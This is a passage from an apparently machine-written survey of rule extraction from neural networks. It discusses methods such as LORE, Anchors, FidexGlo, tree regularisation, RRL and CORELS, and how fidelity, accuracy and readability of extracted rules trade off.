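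On three datasets about income, credit and criminal risk, LORE's tree matched a neural network's answer for the case being explained between 92% and 99% of the time. Its counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Averaged over neural networks and two other types of model, making the changes described in a rule produced the predicted answer only 59% of the time, so an applicant who followed such a rule would often be refused again.

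Better surrogates may help. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested a more flexible kind of tree as a local surrogate. On a diabetes dataset, this tree reached a fidelity of 0.92 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.56 for an ordinary tree. But a simple weighted sum reached 0.89, only slightly less.

### Why two local rules can conflict

Two anchors can apply to the same input and predict different answers. Suppose 100 inputs satisfy a rule that predicts "grant", 100 satisfy a rule that predicts "deny", and four satisfy both. For each of those four, at least one rule must be wrong. But even if the same rule is wrong all four times, its precision is 96%, which is high enough for an anchor.

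Rules can also conflict because the program has tested each one only on cases similar to the one it was made to explain. A rule that the network refuses loans to people with incomes below 900 may hold for young clerks but not for older managers. Anyone who applies it generally will expect the wrong answer for the managers.

The same case can produce different rules because the sampling is random. Guidotti and colleagues explained each case ten times and measured how much the rules overlapped in the inputs they used, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. For neural networks, the average overlap was 0.69 to 0.83 for LORE and 0.53 to 0.79 for Anchors. Different rules for one case may all be correct, but two people in identical situations could receive different reasons.

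Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts between anchors unlikely. If one occurs, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps requiring higher precision. *ReasonX* (2026), which also explains models through surrogate trees, gives each leaf an estimate of how often its prediction matches the original model's. This would at least help a user decide which of two conflicting rules to trust.

### Fidex and FidexGlo on image classifiers

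*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) applies rule extraction to convolutional networks. Fidex extracts a local rule for one image, and FidexGlo combines these rules into a global set.

The method is not purely pedagogical, because the researchers modify the network before training it. They insert a fixed layer that rounds the brightness of each pixel to one of a limited number of levels. The network's answer can then change only when some pixel moves to a different level, so the thresholds between levels are the only ones that can matter. Fidex starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that raises fidelity most, such as "this pixel is brighter than 0.6". It stops when the network gives the same answer for every training image that satisfies the rule, or after 20 steps.

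FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image. It then ranks the rules by how many images they cover and selects from the top until every training image is covered. This takes a lot of computation, because an image of 64 by 64 pixels with 255 possible thresholds per pixel has more than a million possible conditions. To save time, the program ignores a random 80% to 95% of the pixels and thresholds at each step. Even so, one extraction took about 13 hours on 128 processors.

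In a later version, described in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) added conditions about small squares of the image. They first trained a separate network to classify these patches. A rule for the digit 0 can then require that this network give a patch in a certain place at least a 68% probability of being part of a 0.

| Images | Conditions | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules |
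|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | pixels | 99.43% | 96.09% | 96.43% | 6,082 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | pixels and patches | 99.61% | 98.82% | 99.05% | 1,825 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | pixels | 90.81% | 86.21% | 93.06% | 6,765 |
| Happy or unhappy faces | pixels and patches | 92.46% | 86.21% | 91.49% | 7,277 |
| Cracks in buildings | pixels | 99.86% | 99.21% | 99.30% | 1,104 |
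| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | pixels and patches | 92.65% | 72.79% | 76.55% | 22,233 |

The rounding layer and the patches seem to reduce the network's accuracy only slightly. An ordinary network of similar design reached 92.87% on CIFAR-10, 0.2 percentage points more. Replacing the network with the rules lowers accuracy far more, by nearly 20 points on CIFAR-10. The rules' 86% accuracy on the faces is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "unhappy" would be right about 75% of the time.

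The CIFAR-10 rules are short, with about four conditions each, but 22,233 of them are too many for a person to read. Each rule covers six training images on average, so many come close to describing individual pictures. The average digit rule in the same study covers 473 images, probably because digits are centred and similar in size, while a cat or a truck can appear anywhere in the image and from any angle.

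The rules did not cover 24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Boutay and colleagues say that the rule set then adopts the network's answer, which counts as agreement. If their fidelity figure follows this definition, the rules matched the network on only about 69% of the images they covered. The rules also often conflicted. On average, an image satisfied about two rules that agreed with the network and one that did not. According to HES-XPLAIN's documentation, *FidexGlo*, the software runs Fidex on a new image if it finds no suitable rule. It also labels the rules that contradict the network, so a user still needs the network's answer to decide which rules to believe.

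The rules can suggest what a network responds to. For happy faces, several conditions concern the teeth and the corners of the mouth. In the crack detector, one rule covering 4,549 training images requires a dark spot near the centre and a bright one elsewhere. Bologna and colleagues conclude that the network responds to a dark area in the middle of a bright image. This is plausible, but the rule shows only that the network answered "crack" for training images with this pattern. The network may recognise the crack's shape, which conditions on a few separate pixels cannot express.

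Patch conditions are easier to relate to objects, but they depend on a second network that also needs explaining. One rule for trucks includes a condition on how much a patch resembles part of a frog, which Boutay and colleagues attribute to colour. The patch classifier was right about only 33% of CIFAR-10 patches, so the class named in a condition may be a poor description of what the patch shows.

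## Fidelity, size and readability of extracted rules

Researchers usually compare sets of extracted rules by how often they agree with the network (their fidelity), how often they are right, and how many rules they contain. These figures are easy to misread. A set with high fidelity can still contain useless rules, and a perfectly faithful set can be far too long for anyone to use.

### What fidelity reveals about accuracy

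Let N(x) be the network's answer for an input x, R(x) the rules' answer, and y(x) the true answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines the two measures in a way that amounts to this:

fidelity = share of test cases with R(x) = N(x)

accuracy of the rules = share of test cases with R(x) = y(x)

The network's accuracy is the share of cases with N(x) = y(x).

Fidelity limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. Let p be the share of cases in which only the rules are right, and q the share in which only the network is right. Cases in which both are right add equally to both accuracies, so

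accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network = p − q

Whenever only one of them is right, they have given different answers. The sum p + q therefore cannot exceed the share of disagreements, which is 1 − fidelity. Because p and q are never negative, the difference between them cannot exceed their sum:

|accuracy of the rules − accuracy of the network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the rules agree with it on 950. The rules' accuracy must lie between 85%, if the network is right in all 50 disagreements, and 95%, if the rules are right in all 50.

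Similar accuracy is poor evidence that rules describe a network, because rules can be about as accurate as the network and still make different mistakes, as with Trieu and Son's programs.

High fidelity does not guarantee that the rules reproduce the network's mistakes. If the rules agree with the network on 950 of 1,000 cases, and the network is wrong on 100, the rules could repeat all 100 mistakes or only 50 of them. Towell and Shavlik's DNA rules, for instance, rarely repeated their network's mistakes.

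### When "always no" is a faithful rule

High fidelity is also easy to achieve if the network nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a network screens patients for a rare disease and answers "no" 98% of the time. The single rule "always no" then has a fidelity of 98%, although it doesn't explain why the network sometimes answers "yes".

Reporting fidelity separately for each answer shows when a rule only repeats the network's most common answer. A rule that always predicts "no" matches all of the network's "no" answers and none of its "yes" answers, so its average fidelity over the two is 50%. The rules can also be compared with the best constant answer. If "always no" disagrees with the network on 2% of cases and a set of rules disagrees on 1%, the rules have removed half of the disagreements.

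Ables, Childers and colleagues (2024) report one of the highest fidelity figures in the field in *Eclectic Rule Extraction for Explainability of Deep Neural Network based Intrusion Detection*. They extracted rules from networks that classify computer traffic as harmless or malicious, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Like ECLAIRE, their method trains one tree on a hidden layer and another on the inputs. The abstract reports rules with "99.9% accuracy", which here means fidelity, or how often the rules gave the same answer as the network. The network itself was right 93.1% of the time.

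The 99.9% applies to one of two datasets, CIC-IDS-2017, and to large rule sets. Limiting the number of leaves in each tree made the rules shorter and less faithful:

| Maximum leaves per tree | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Fidelity | Accuracy | Extraction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,686 | 14.2 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 2.6 hours |
| 100 | 188 | 8.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 30 minutes |
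| 10 | 20 | 4.7 | 97.6% | 91.5% | 11 minutes |

Ables and colleagues do not state what share of the traffic was harmless, or what share the network classified as harmless. They warn that accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common, but they do not report fidelity separately for each class.

If the network had classified 98% of cases as "harmless", the single rule "always harmless" would disagree with it on 2% of cases. The largest extracted rule set would still be impressive, because it would disagree on only about 0.1%. But the 20 rules that a person might read would be slightly less faithful than the constant rule. With more evenly balanced classes, the same 20 rules would be an achievement.

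Fidelity of 99.9% also means that the rules copied nearly all the network's mistakes. The network was wrong on 6.9% of cases and the rules disagreed with it on about 0.1%, so they must have repeated at least 98% of its errors. On the other dataset, UNSW-NB15, fidelity was 99.1% with 2,380 rules, which guarantees only that the rules repeated at least about 86% of the network's errors.

However, many different rule sets can be equally faithful. On CIC-IDS-2017, a set of 905 rules from the first hidden layer and a set of 909 from the second both reached 99.9% fidelity. The combined set had 1,686 rules, which suggests that the two shared only about 130. Many of the others may differ only in details such as thresholds, but fidelity cannot show which set is closer to how the network works.

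### Fidelity depends on the test cases

A fidelity figure applies only to inputs like those in the test. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) discusses decision trees that imitate existing programs for driving cars. The largest trees gave the right action for more than 99.9% of an unseen test set, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

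One reason is that a driver's actions affect what it encounters next. If a tree disagrees with the original program at random on one decision in 1,000, the two have only a 37% chance of agreeing on 1,000 decisions in a row. After a disagreement, the car may be in a position the original program would never have reached, where nobody has measured the tree's fidelity. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity in situations the original program encounters from fidelity in situations the tree encounters.

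In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) replaced the last layer of a digit classifier with rules. On ordinary digits, the rules for single output units matched those units 99.6% of the time. They also made 1,000 adversarial examples, all of which the network misclassified. The system with rules classified 376 of them correctly, so it disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these images.

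### Faithful rules or accurate rules

The result on adversarial examples is good for recognising digits but bad for explaining the network. Zhou calls this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a case wrong, the extracted rules must either repeat its error and lose accuracy or give the true answer and lose fidelity.

In the earlier example, the network was right on 900 of 1,000 cases. Rules with 100% fidelity must be right on exactly 900. Rules that are right on 950 must disagree with the network on at least 50, so their fidelity is at most 95%. No set of rules can have both 100% fidelity and 100% accuracy unless the network is perfect.

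At the time, researchers commonly judged rules by fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility together. (Consistency means that rules extracted after different training runs classify test cases in the same way.) Zhou argues that this list confuses two goals, and that each goal requires dropping one criterion:

- Someone who wants an accurate, readable model can use the network as a tool for finding one. Fidelity is then irrelevant.
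- Someone who wants to understand the network needs fidelity. Accuracy is then irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they conceal its faults.

Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees serve the first goal because they replace the network, while the intrusion-detection rules serve the second because the network still makes the decisions.

Bewley agrees that there is no coherent compromise between replacing a network and explaining it, and adds that researchers often train a model for one goal and test it for the other. In one study he cites, a tree trained to imitate a network playing a Mario game earned about 30% less reward than the network, and doubling the tree's size did not help. The lower reward shows that the tree was a poor replacement, but reward does not measure how well the tree explained the network's choices.

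The argument about what to optimise is convincing, but fidelity and accuracy conflict only in cases the network gets wrong. When the network is right and the rules are wrong, correcting the rules improves both. Boutay and colleagues' rules for CIFAR-10 were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than their network, so the rules could have improved a great deal on both measures before anyone had to choose between them. The choice matters most once the rules are about as accurate as the network.

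### Exact translation into a tree

Perfect fidelity is possible for many networks. A ReLU unit, a very common type, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the on and off units are known, the rest of the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. A decision tree can therefore test the units one after another and finish with a single weighted sum of the inputs.

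Take a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3)

It answers "yes" if 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 is above zero. There are four on-off patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Final sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | no |
| on | off | 2x₁ − 3 | yes if x₁ > 1.5 |
| off | on | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | no, because x₁ + x₂ is above 3 |
| on | on | x₁ − x₂ | yes if x₁ > x₂ |

After removing redundant conditions, two rules describe the network exactly:

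- IF x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 AND x₁ > 1.5 THEN yes
- IF x₁ + x₂ > 3 AND x₁ > x₂ THEN yes

In *An Exact Transformation from Deep Neural Networks to Multi-Class Multivariate Decision Trees*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) introduced EC-DT, which translates a neural network into a decision tree layer by layer. The tree gives the same answers as the network, so it has the same accuracy.

Each extra hidden unit can double the number of activation patterns. Twenty units allow up to 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, and the 128 hidden units of an intrusion-detection network allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Fewer patterns can occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, a single layer of 20 units divides the plane with 20 lines, which create at most 211 regions and therefore at most 211 patterns. With 20 or more inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible.

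A single path through such a tree is much shorter, with at most 20 tests and a final sum. But the tests are oblique, so each may involve every input, and a person following the path does much the same arithmetic as the network. Nguyen and colleagues also developed Deep C-Net, which produces more compact trees but is not exact.

The same problem arises when every input is either true or false. A program can then try every combination of inputs and write a rule for each one that produces a given answer. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler say in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that these rules are usually as hard to understand as the network.

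Removing redundant rules sometimes makes the extracted set much smaller. In one example from Lehmann and colleagues, a network had learned five rules about the Loch Ness monster, such as "if Nessie is an animal then she is a dragon". Trying every combination gave 72 rules, which they reduced to the original five. Another example started from a table of data in which the right answer was "yes" if exactly two of six attributes had their first value. The result still had 104 rules, mainly because the program had to represent attributes with three or four possible values by pairs of true-or-false variables.

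They also prove that if rules may contain NOT, there may be no unique set without redundancy. For example, these rules are true whenever three inputs are not all the same:

- p AND NOT q
- q AND NOT r
- r AND NOT p

So are these:

- q AND NOT p
- r AND NOT q
- p AND NOT r

Both rule sets are exact and equally short, but they share no rules. Even with 100% fidelity, the conditions a reader sees may depend on which set the extraction program returns.

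Odense concludes that neural networks and symbolic systems differ mainly in representation. A symbolic system can imitate most networks as closely as desired but may be no easier to interpret. It is more useful to ask how much fidelity remains when the rules have to be short.

### Accuracy against complexity, layer by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez measured this for individual units, using the M-of-N search from Odense's thesis. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

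error + β × complexity

where a larger β favours simpler rules. To measure complexity, they count the conditions needed to write the rule as separate conjunctions, take the logarithm, and divide by the largest value possible for that number of inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1.

For example, "3 of 4" stands for four conjunctions of three conditions, or 12 conditions in total. For a unit with 25 inputs, this rule has a complexity of about 0.14. "5 of 13" stands for 6,435 conditions and has a complexity of about 0.49, while a single condition has a complexity of 0. The researchers found rules of all three sizes for one unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The single-condition rule made about five times as many errors as the "5 of 13" rule.

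Rules for the final layer could be much simpler with little loss:

| Images | Complexity, β = 0 | Agreement, β = 0 | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

As with the "always no" rule, these figures are less impressive than they look because only about one image in ten shows any given digit. A rule that never predicts "7" would therefore match the network's unit for 7 about 90% of the time. The simpler rules still remove most of the remaining disagreements.

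The earlier layers were harder to describe with rules. In two of the three digit networks, the layer just before the final one was the hardest, and more complex rules were still inaccurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs each have a small effect, so none is important enough to appear in a rule, but together they often change the result.

Even the final layer was not always easy to describe with rules. The third digit network had learned its earlier layers by reconstructing images instead of classifying them. Its second-to-last layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but no rule, however complex, described its final layer accurately.

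The test was also lenient, because the program gave each layer's rules the network's real activations as inputs, so errors could not carry over from one layer to the next. But the search considered only M-of-N rules and did not try every combination, so better rules may exist. On small networks, a slower program searching for the best possible rules did only slightly better. The results make it unlikely that short M-of-N rules can explain a whole deep network, but they do not rule out other kinds of description.

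### How hard it is to find and check rules

Better programs can't remove all these difficulties. Zhou reports a 1996 result by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a program can still work well on many ordinary networks. Since both tasks are hard, Golea's result is no reason to prefer learning from data to extraction.

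Checking extracted rules is also hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every possible input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether clauses such as "a or b or not c" can all be satisfied by the same choice of true or false for each variable. In the network, one unit per clause outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The last unit adds up these outputs, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and replaces a negative result with zero. With three clauses, it outputs 3 − 2 = 1 if all hold and 0 otherwise.

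The rule "the output is always below 1" is true of this network only if the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would therefore also solve such puzzles quickly, and solving them is a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

Counterexamples to a rule are easier to confirm than the rule itself because of the on-off patterns. Given the right pattern, a program only has to solve a system of linear inequalities, which is fast. To show that a rule has no exceptions, it might have to consider every pattern. Thrun's interval method avoids this by working with ranges of activations, but it cannot confirm every true rule.

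Wurm also considers sets of rules that aren't tied to a particular network. Deciding whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set is at least as hard as the checking problem, and so is deciding whether the rules determine the output for every input. Decision trees avoid the corresponding problems for class labels, because each input reaches exactly one leaf and each leaf assigns one label.

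Another of his theorems shows that a finite set of ordinary, oblique or M-of-N rules can determine a network's exact numerical output for every input only if that output is always the same. For example, if a network outputs its input, x, a rule can state that the output is between 0.8 and 0.9 whenever x is, but many other functions also obey that rule. The theorem still allows rules to reproduce class labels exactly, but it means that rules about a bank's credit scores, for instance, may not preserve the ranking of two applicants who fall under the same rule.

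### Whether people can use the rules

Most papers on rule extraction count rules and conditions instead of testing whether people understand them. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...*, did test this. They asked 51 business students to answer questions using decision tables, decision trees, IF-THEN rules or oblique rules, and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence.

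Decision tables did best on all three measures, and the students also found them easiest to use. Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and lower confidence. Readability therefore depends on presentation as well as size, since a table and a list of rules can express the same decisions.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied different kinds of complexity. They gave online workers sets of rules about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that the workers could not rely on prior knowledge. The workers used the rules to predict an answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a suggested answer would become right or wrong if the inputs changed.

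More complex rules mainly slowed people down, and introducing newly defined concepts had a larger effect than repeating the same conditions. This matters for systems such as Trieu and Son's, which keep a program short by letting rules refer to intermediate units. The program may have fewer conditions, but readers must remember what each intermediate result means.

These experiments tested whether people could apply rules, not whether they could predict a network. The two sources of error can add up. In Ming and colleagues' study, volunteers answered 95% of the questions about rules correctly, and rules for the diabetes network had a fidelity of about 90%. If people applied those rules equally well and the errors were independent, they would predict the network's answer about 86% of the time:

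0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The second term counts cases in which a person misapplies a wrong rule and arrives at the network's answer by luck.

People may also understand a rule without making better decisions. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules, examples and no explanation in a simulated system that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither rules nor examples helped them make better decisions, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was wrong. Each explanation covered a single decision, so the results may not apply to someone who studies a complete set of rules.

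Short rules are not always the most convincing. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgements of rules from crowd workers. The workers showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some subject areas they weakly preferred longer ones.

They relate this to known errors in human reasoning. Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce the number of cases it covers, but it may make the rule resemble a typical case more closely. For example, "high glucose, obese and over 50" may sound like a better description of a diabetic patient than "high glucose", even if the extra conditions hardly improve the prediction.

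Ables and colleagues similarly suggest that some users may find longer rules and larger rule sets more trustworthy. They acknowledge that their largest sets are hard for people to work through, and they did not test any of them with security analysts.

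## Training models to be rules, or to yield them

Rules extracted from an ordinary network are often too long to read or too simple to match the network. Some researchers therefore change the training so that short rules describe the trained network well. Others use rule-based learning, in which the model is itself a set of rules.

### Penalising large trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) introduced tree regularisation in *Beyond Sparsity*. They train a network to minimise

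error + λ × (average path length)

To find the average path length, a program trains a decision tree to imitate the network and counts the tests each input goes through before reaching a leaf. If 60% of patients reach a leaf after one test and 40% after three, the average is 1.8.

Building a tree involves discrete choices, so backpropagation can't calculate how a small change in the network's weights would affect the path length. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. They periodically build real trees to give it training examples. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it.

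The tests of tree regularisation used networks that read medical records or speech one time step at a time. The records covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 people with HIV. The measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Among sepsis networks that decision trees with average path lengths of 2 to 10 could imitate, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than ordinary penalties on the weights did.

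Wu and colleagues say their models are easier to follow "without sacrificing predictive power". This is true compared with equally simple networks, but making the networks simpler did reduce their predictive power. To predict the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88, a network needed an average path length of 60, which is a lot of tests to follow by hand. Combining the network with a simpler statistical model reduced the average path length to 28.

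On the medical tasks, the trees gave the same answer as their networks in 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, but a tree for this task was still useful. It predicted high death rates for some young patients with no organ failure, which raised the suspicion that something missing from the records had affected the training.

The method needs little extra computation if the estimator is updated infrequently. On the speech data, updating it every 25 rounds of training added less than 4% to the time per round, while updating it every round nearly doubled the time. When a single small tree imitates a network poorly, Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, encourage the network to resemble a different small tree in each of several predefined contexts.

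### Few connections and on-off units

Extracting rules layer by layer is easier if each unit has few inputs and is clearly either on or off. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) retrained networks to have both properties. To reduce the number of inputs, their program removes one connection at a time, retrains the network, and restores the connection if accuracy ends up more than 1% below its original level. To make units more clearly on or off, it adds a penalty that pushes activations towards −1 or 1, the ends of their range.

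The experiments used 20 artificial datasets, each based on a logical function of up to 14 inputs, and networks that had learned these functions perfectly. Removing connections made the rules that DeepRED extracted much more compact without substantially changing their accuracy. It also concentrated more information in the remaining units, so a single threshold per unit no longer described them well. Making the units switch-like beforehand solved this problem, but the program could then remove far fewer connections.

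González and colleagues also gave the extraction program only a quarter of the possible inputs. Rules from the sparse networks predicted the answers for the rest better than C4.5 did in 16 of 20 comparisons. These comparisons favour the networks, because they had already learned from every possible input and C4.5 had not.

In one dataset, the task is to tell whether an odd number of eight inputs are 1. DeepRED can recover the right structure from the network that Zilke built by hand for this task. The rules that González and colleagues extracted from trained networks never did better than guessing on new inputs, even after they retrained the networks. The hand-built and trained networks compute the same function, so the difference must come from how training arranged the computation.

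Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead change the function that turns a unit's weighted sum into its activation. In their system, *Bern2Edge*, each unit learns this function as a smooth curve that can rise and fall several times. The curve's turning points divide the possible weighted sums into ranges, which become candidate conditions for rules. The rule version loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Its conditions are hard to read because they are oblique, meaning each one combines several inputs, but the rules help the model run on small, low-power chips.

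### Elite BackProp

Rules about images need units that respond to something recognisable. *Elite BackProp*, by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, gives each class a small "elite" of filters, those that have responded most strongly to its images so far. During training, it penalises other filters that respond to images of that class. A filter can belong to more than one elite, so a tree detector can help recognise both forest roads and streets.

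The researchers started with VGG-16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further to distinguish forest roads, highways and streets in one small task and six kinds of animals in another. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the network, using only which filters in its last convolutional layer were strongly active.

| Task | Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Filters used in rules |
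|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Ordinary | 87.46% | 78.95% | 82.35% | 56 | 44 |
| Roads | Elite BackProp | 89.47% | 84.48% | 89.87% | 36 | 12 |
| Animals | Ordinary | 86.49% | 57.18% | 57.68% | 63 | 54 |
| Animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 71.48% | 72.69% | 32 | 26 |

Kasioumis and colleagues report sparse activations "with no accuracy loss", which is true compared with the ordinary VGG-16. But two other sparsity methods reached about 92% accuracy on the animals, so the ordinary network was not a strong baseline. The claim also covers only the network. Replacing the network with the rules would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points on the roads and nearly 18 on the animals.

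Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding units for responding to a single class lowered accuracy. Elite BackProp may have avoided this because classes can share filters, or because tasks with three or six classes need only a few of the layer's 512 filters. It is unclear whether Elite BackProp would also work on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without losing accuracy.

### Learning rules by gradient descent

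A rule either includes a condition or leaves it out, so it cannot change gradually as the weights of a network do. Differentiable rule learners get round this by giving each possible condition a weight between 0 and 1 during training. One of them is the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*. Its basic AND and OR units compute

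AND = [1 − w₁(1 − h₁)] × [1 − w₂(1 − h₂)] × …

OR = 1 − (1 − w₁h₁) × (1 − w₂h₂) × …

where each h is an input and each w its weight. A weight of 1 includes a condition fully and a weight of 0 removes it. With inputs (1, 0) and weights (1, 0.2), the AND unit outputs 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

The finished model can use only weights of 0 and 1, so the trained weights have to be rounded, which can change the model's answers. In the example, the weights become (1, 0) and the output rises to 1. In a large model, many such changes can make the rounded rules behave quite differently from the trained model.

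Wang and colleagues' solution, gradient grafting, uses the rounded model to measure the error and the unrounded model to decide how to correct it:

change in w = −η × (∂error/∂rounded output) × (∂unrounded output/∂w)

Suppose the right answer in the example is 0. The rounded rule is "h₁", which wrongly gives 1. If the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, its slope with respect to the output is 1. In the unrounded model, the slope of the output with respect to w₂ is −1. With η = 0.1, the step raises w₂ from 0.2 to 0.3. After four such steps w₂ is 0.6, which rounds to 1. The rule is now "h₁ AND h₂", which gives the right answer.

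Long products can also nearly stop training, because they make the slopes very small. If 100 conditions with inputs of 0 each contribute a factor of 0.9, the slope for any one weight is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. RRL therefore replaces the product v with 1/(1 − log v). This is still 1 when v is 1 and approaches 0 as v does, but the slope in the example rises to about 0.008.

RRL's last layer gives each rule a weight and adds up the results, as a scorecard does. In a model that predicts which customers will open a deposit account, the rule with the largest weight uses five attributes, including marital status, bank balance and the outcome of an earlier sales campaign.

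Wang and colleagues compared RRL with other models on 13 datasets, using an F1 score that weights all classes equally, however rare. The other models included an ordinary neural network without convolutional layers and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Dataset | RRL | Ordinary network | XGBoost | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.72 | 73.55 | 80.64 | 77.77 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 96.15 | 92.34 | 96.38 | 88.20 |
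| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 86.33 | 83.07 | 86.69 | 82.44 |
| Human activity | 98.17 | 98.27 | 99.38 | 94.24 |
| Pictures of clothing | 89.01 | 89.36 | 89.82 | 80.49 |

RRL beat the ordinary network on ten datasets, tied on one, and lost on two by less than half a point. Some of the wins came mostly from the network doing badly. On a small wine dataset, for example, the network scored 76.07, while logistic regression, which is a weighted sum, scored 95.16. Convolutional networks would also be a harder test for RRL on the pictures of clothing. Wang and colleagues describe RRL as limited to structured data.

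They measured a model's size by counting its connections instead of its rules, because rules can share parts. Large models contained many rules with small weights, which made them more accurate but harder to understand. A user who wants a short list may therefore have to accept a lower score than the table gives.

Newer methods try to get more accuracy from fewer rules. In *TT-Sparse*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) let each unit choose a few inputs and learn a truth table, which gives an output for every combination of them. A unit with three inputs has eight combinations. If it learns to output 1 whenever at least two inputs are true, a standard algorithm turns its table into

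(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

The conversion is exact, so it loses no fidelity. Soegeng and colleagues report better predictions and lower complexity than the best existing methods across 28 datasets.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) adds NOT operations and terms that account for unobserved data, and learns IF-THEN rules for medical and industrial problems. FLARE, the method in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, uses fuzzy rules, which can be partly true, and adds up their evidence. Wang and colleagues avoided fuzzy rules because they consider them much harder to understand than rules that either apply or don't.

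### Searching for the best possible list

Gradient descent can't show that no better set of rules exists. CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, can prove this for short lists. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than half a percentage point.

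The program builds lists one rule at a time. The first rule that matches a case decides the answer, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 34% of cases. With a penalty of 0.005 per rule, its total is 0.355. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of cases, its total will be at least 0.36, so the program can discard every list that starts with those two rules. Once it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one found is certain to be optimal.

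Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. There were 122 possible conditions. Checking every list of up to five rules would take about nine hours, but CORELS needed 36 seconds. One typical list predicts a new charge for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences
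- anyone with more than three previous offences

The rule lists CORELS produced were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Eight other learning methods did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy, but none of them was a neural network.

The guarantee covers only the training data, the chosen λ and lists made from the conditions supplied. Other kinds of rules can do better. On the income data, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 70.56 for CORELS, about ten points below RRL, although CORELS minimises errors rather than optimising F1. Longer lists also take longer to certify. On data about New York police stops, lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.0025 lengthened the best list from three rules to between six and ten, and search time rose from about one minute to 27 minutes.

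### Networks that supply the symbols

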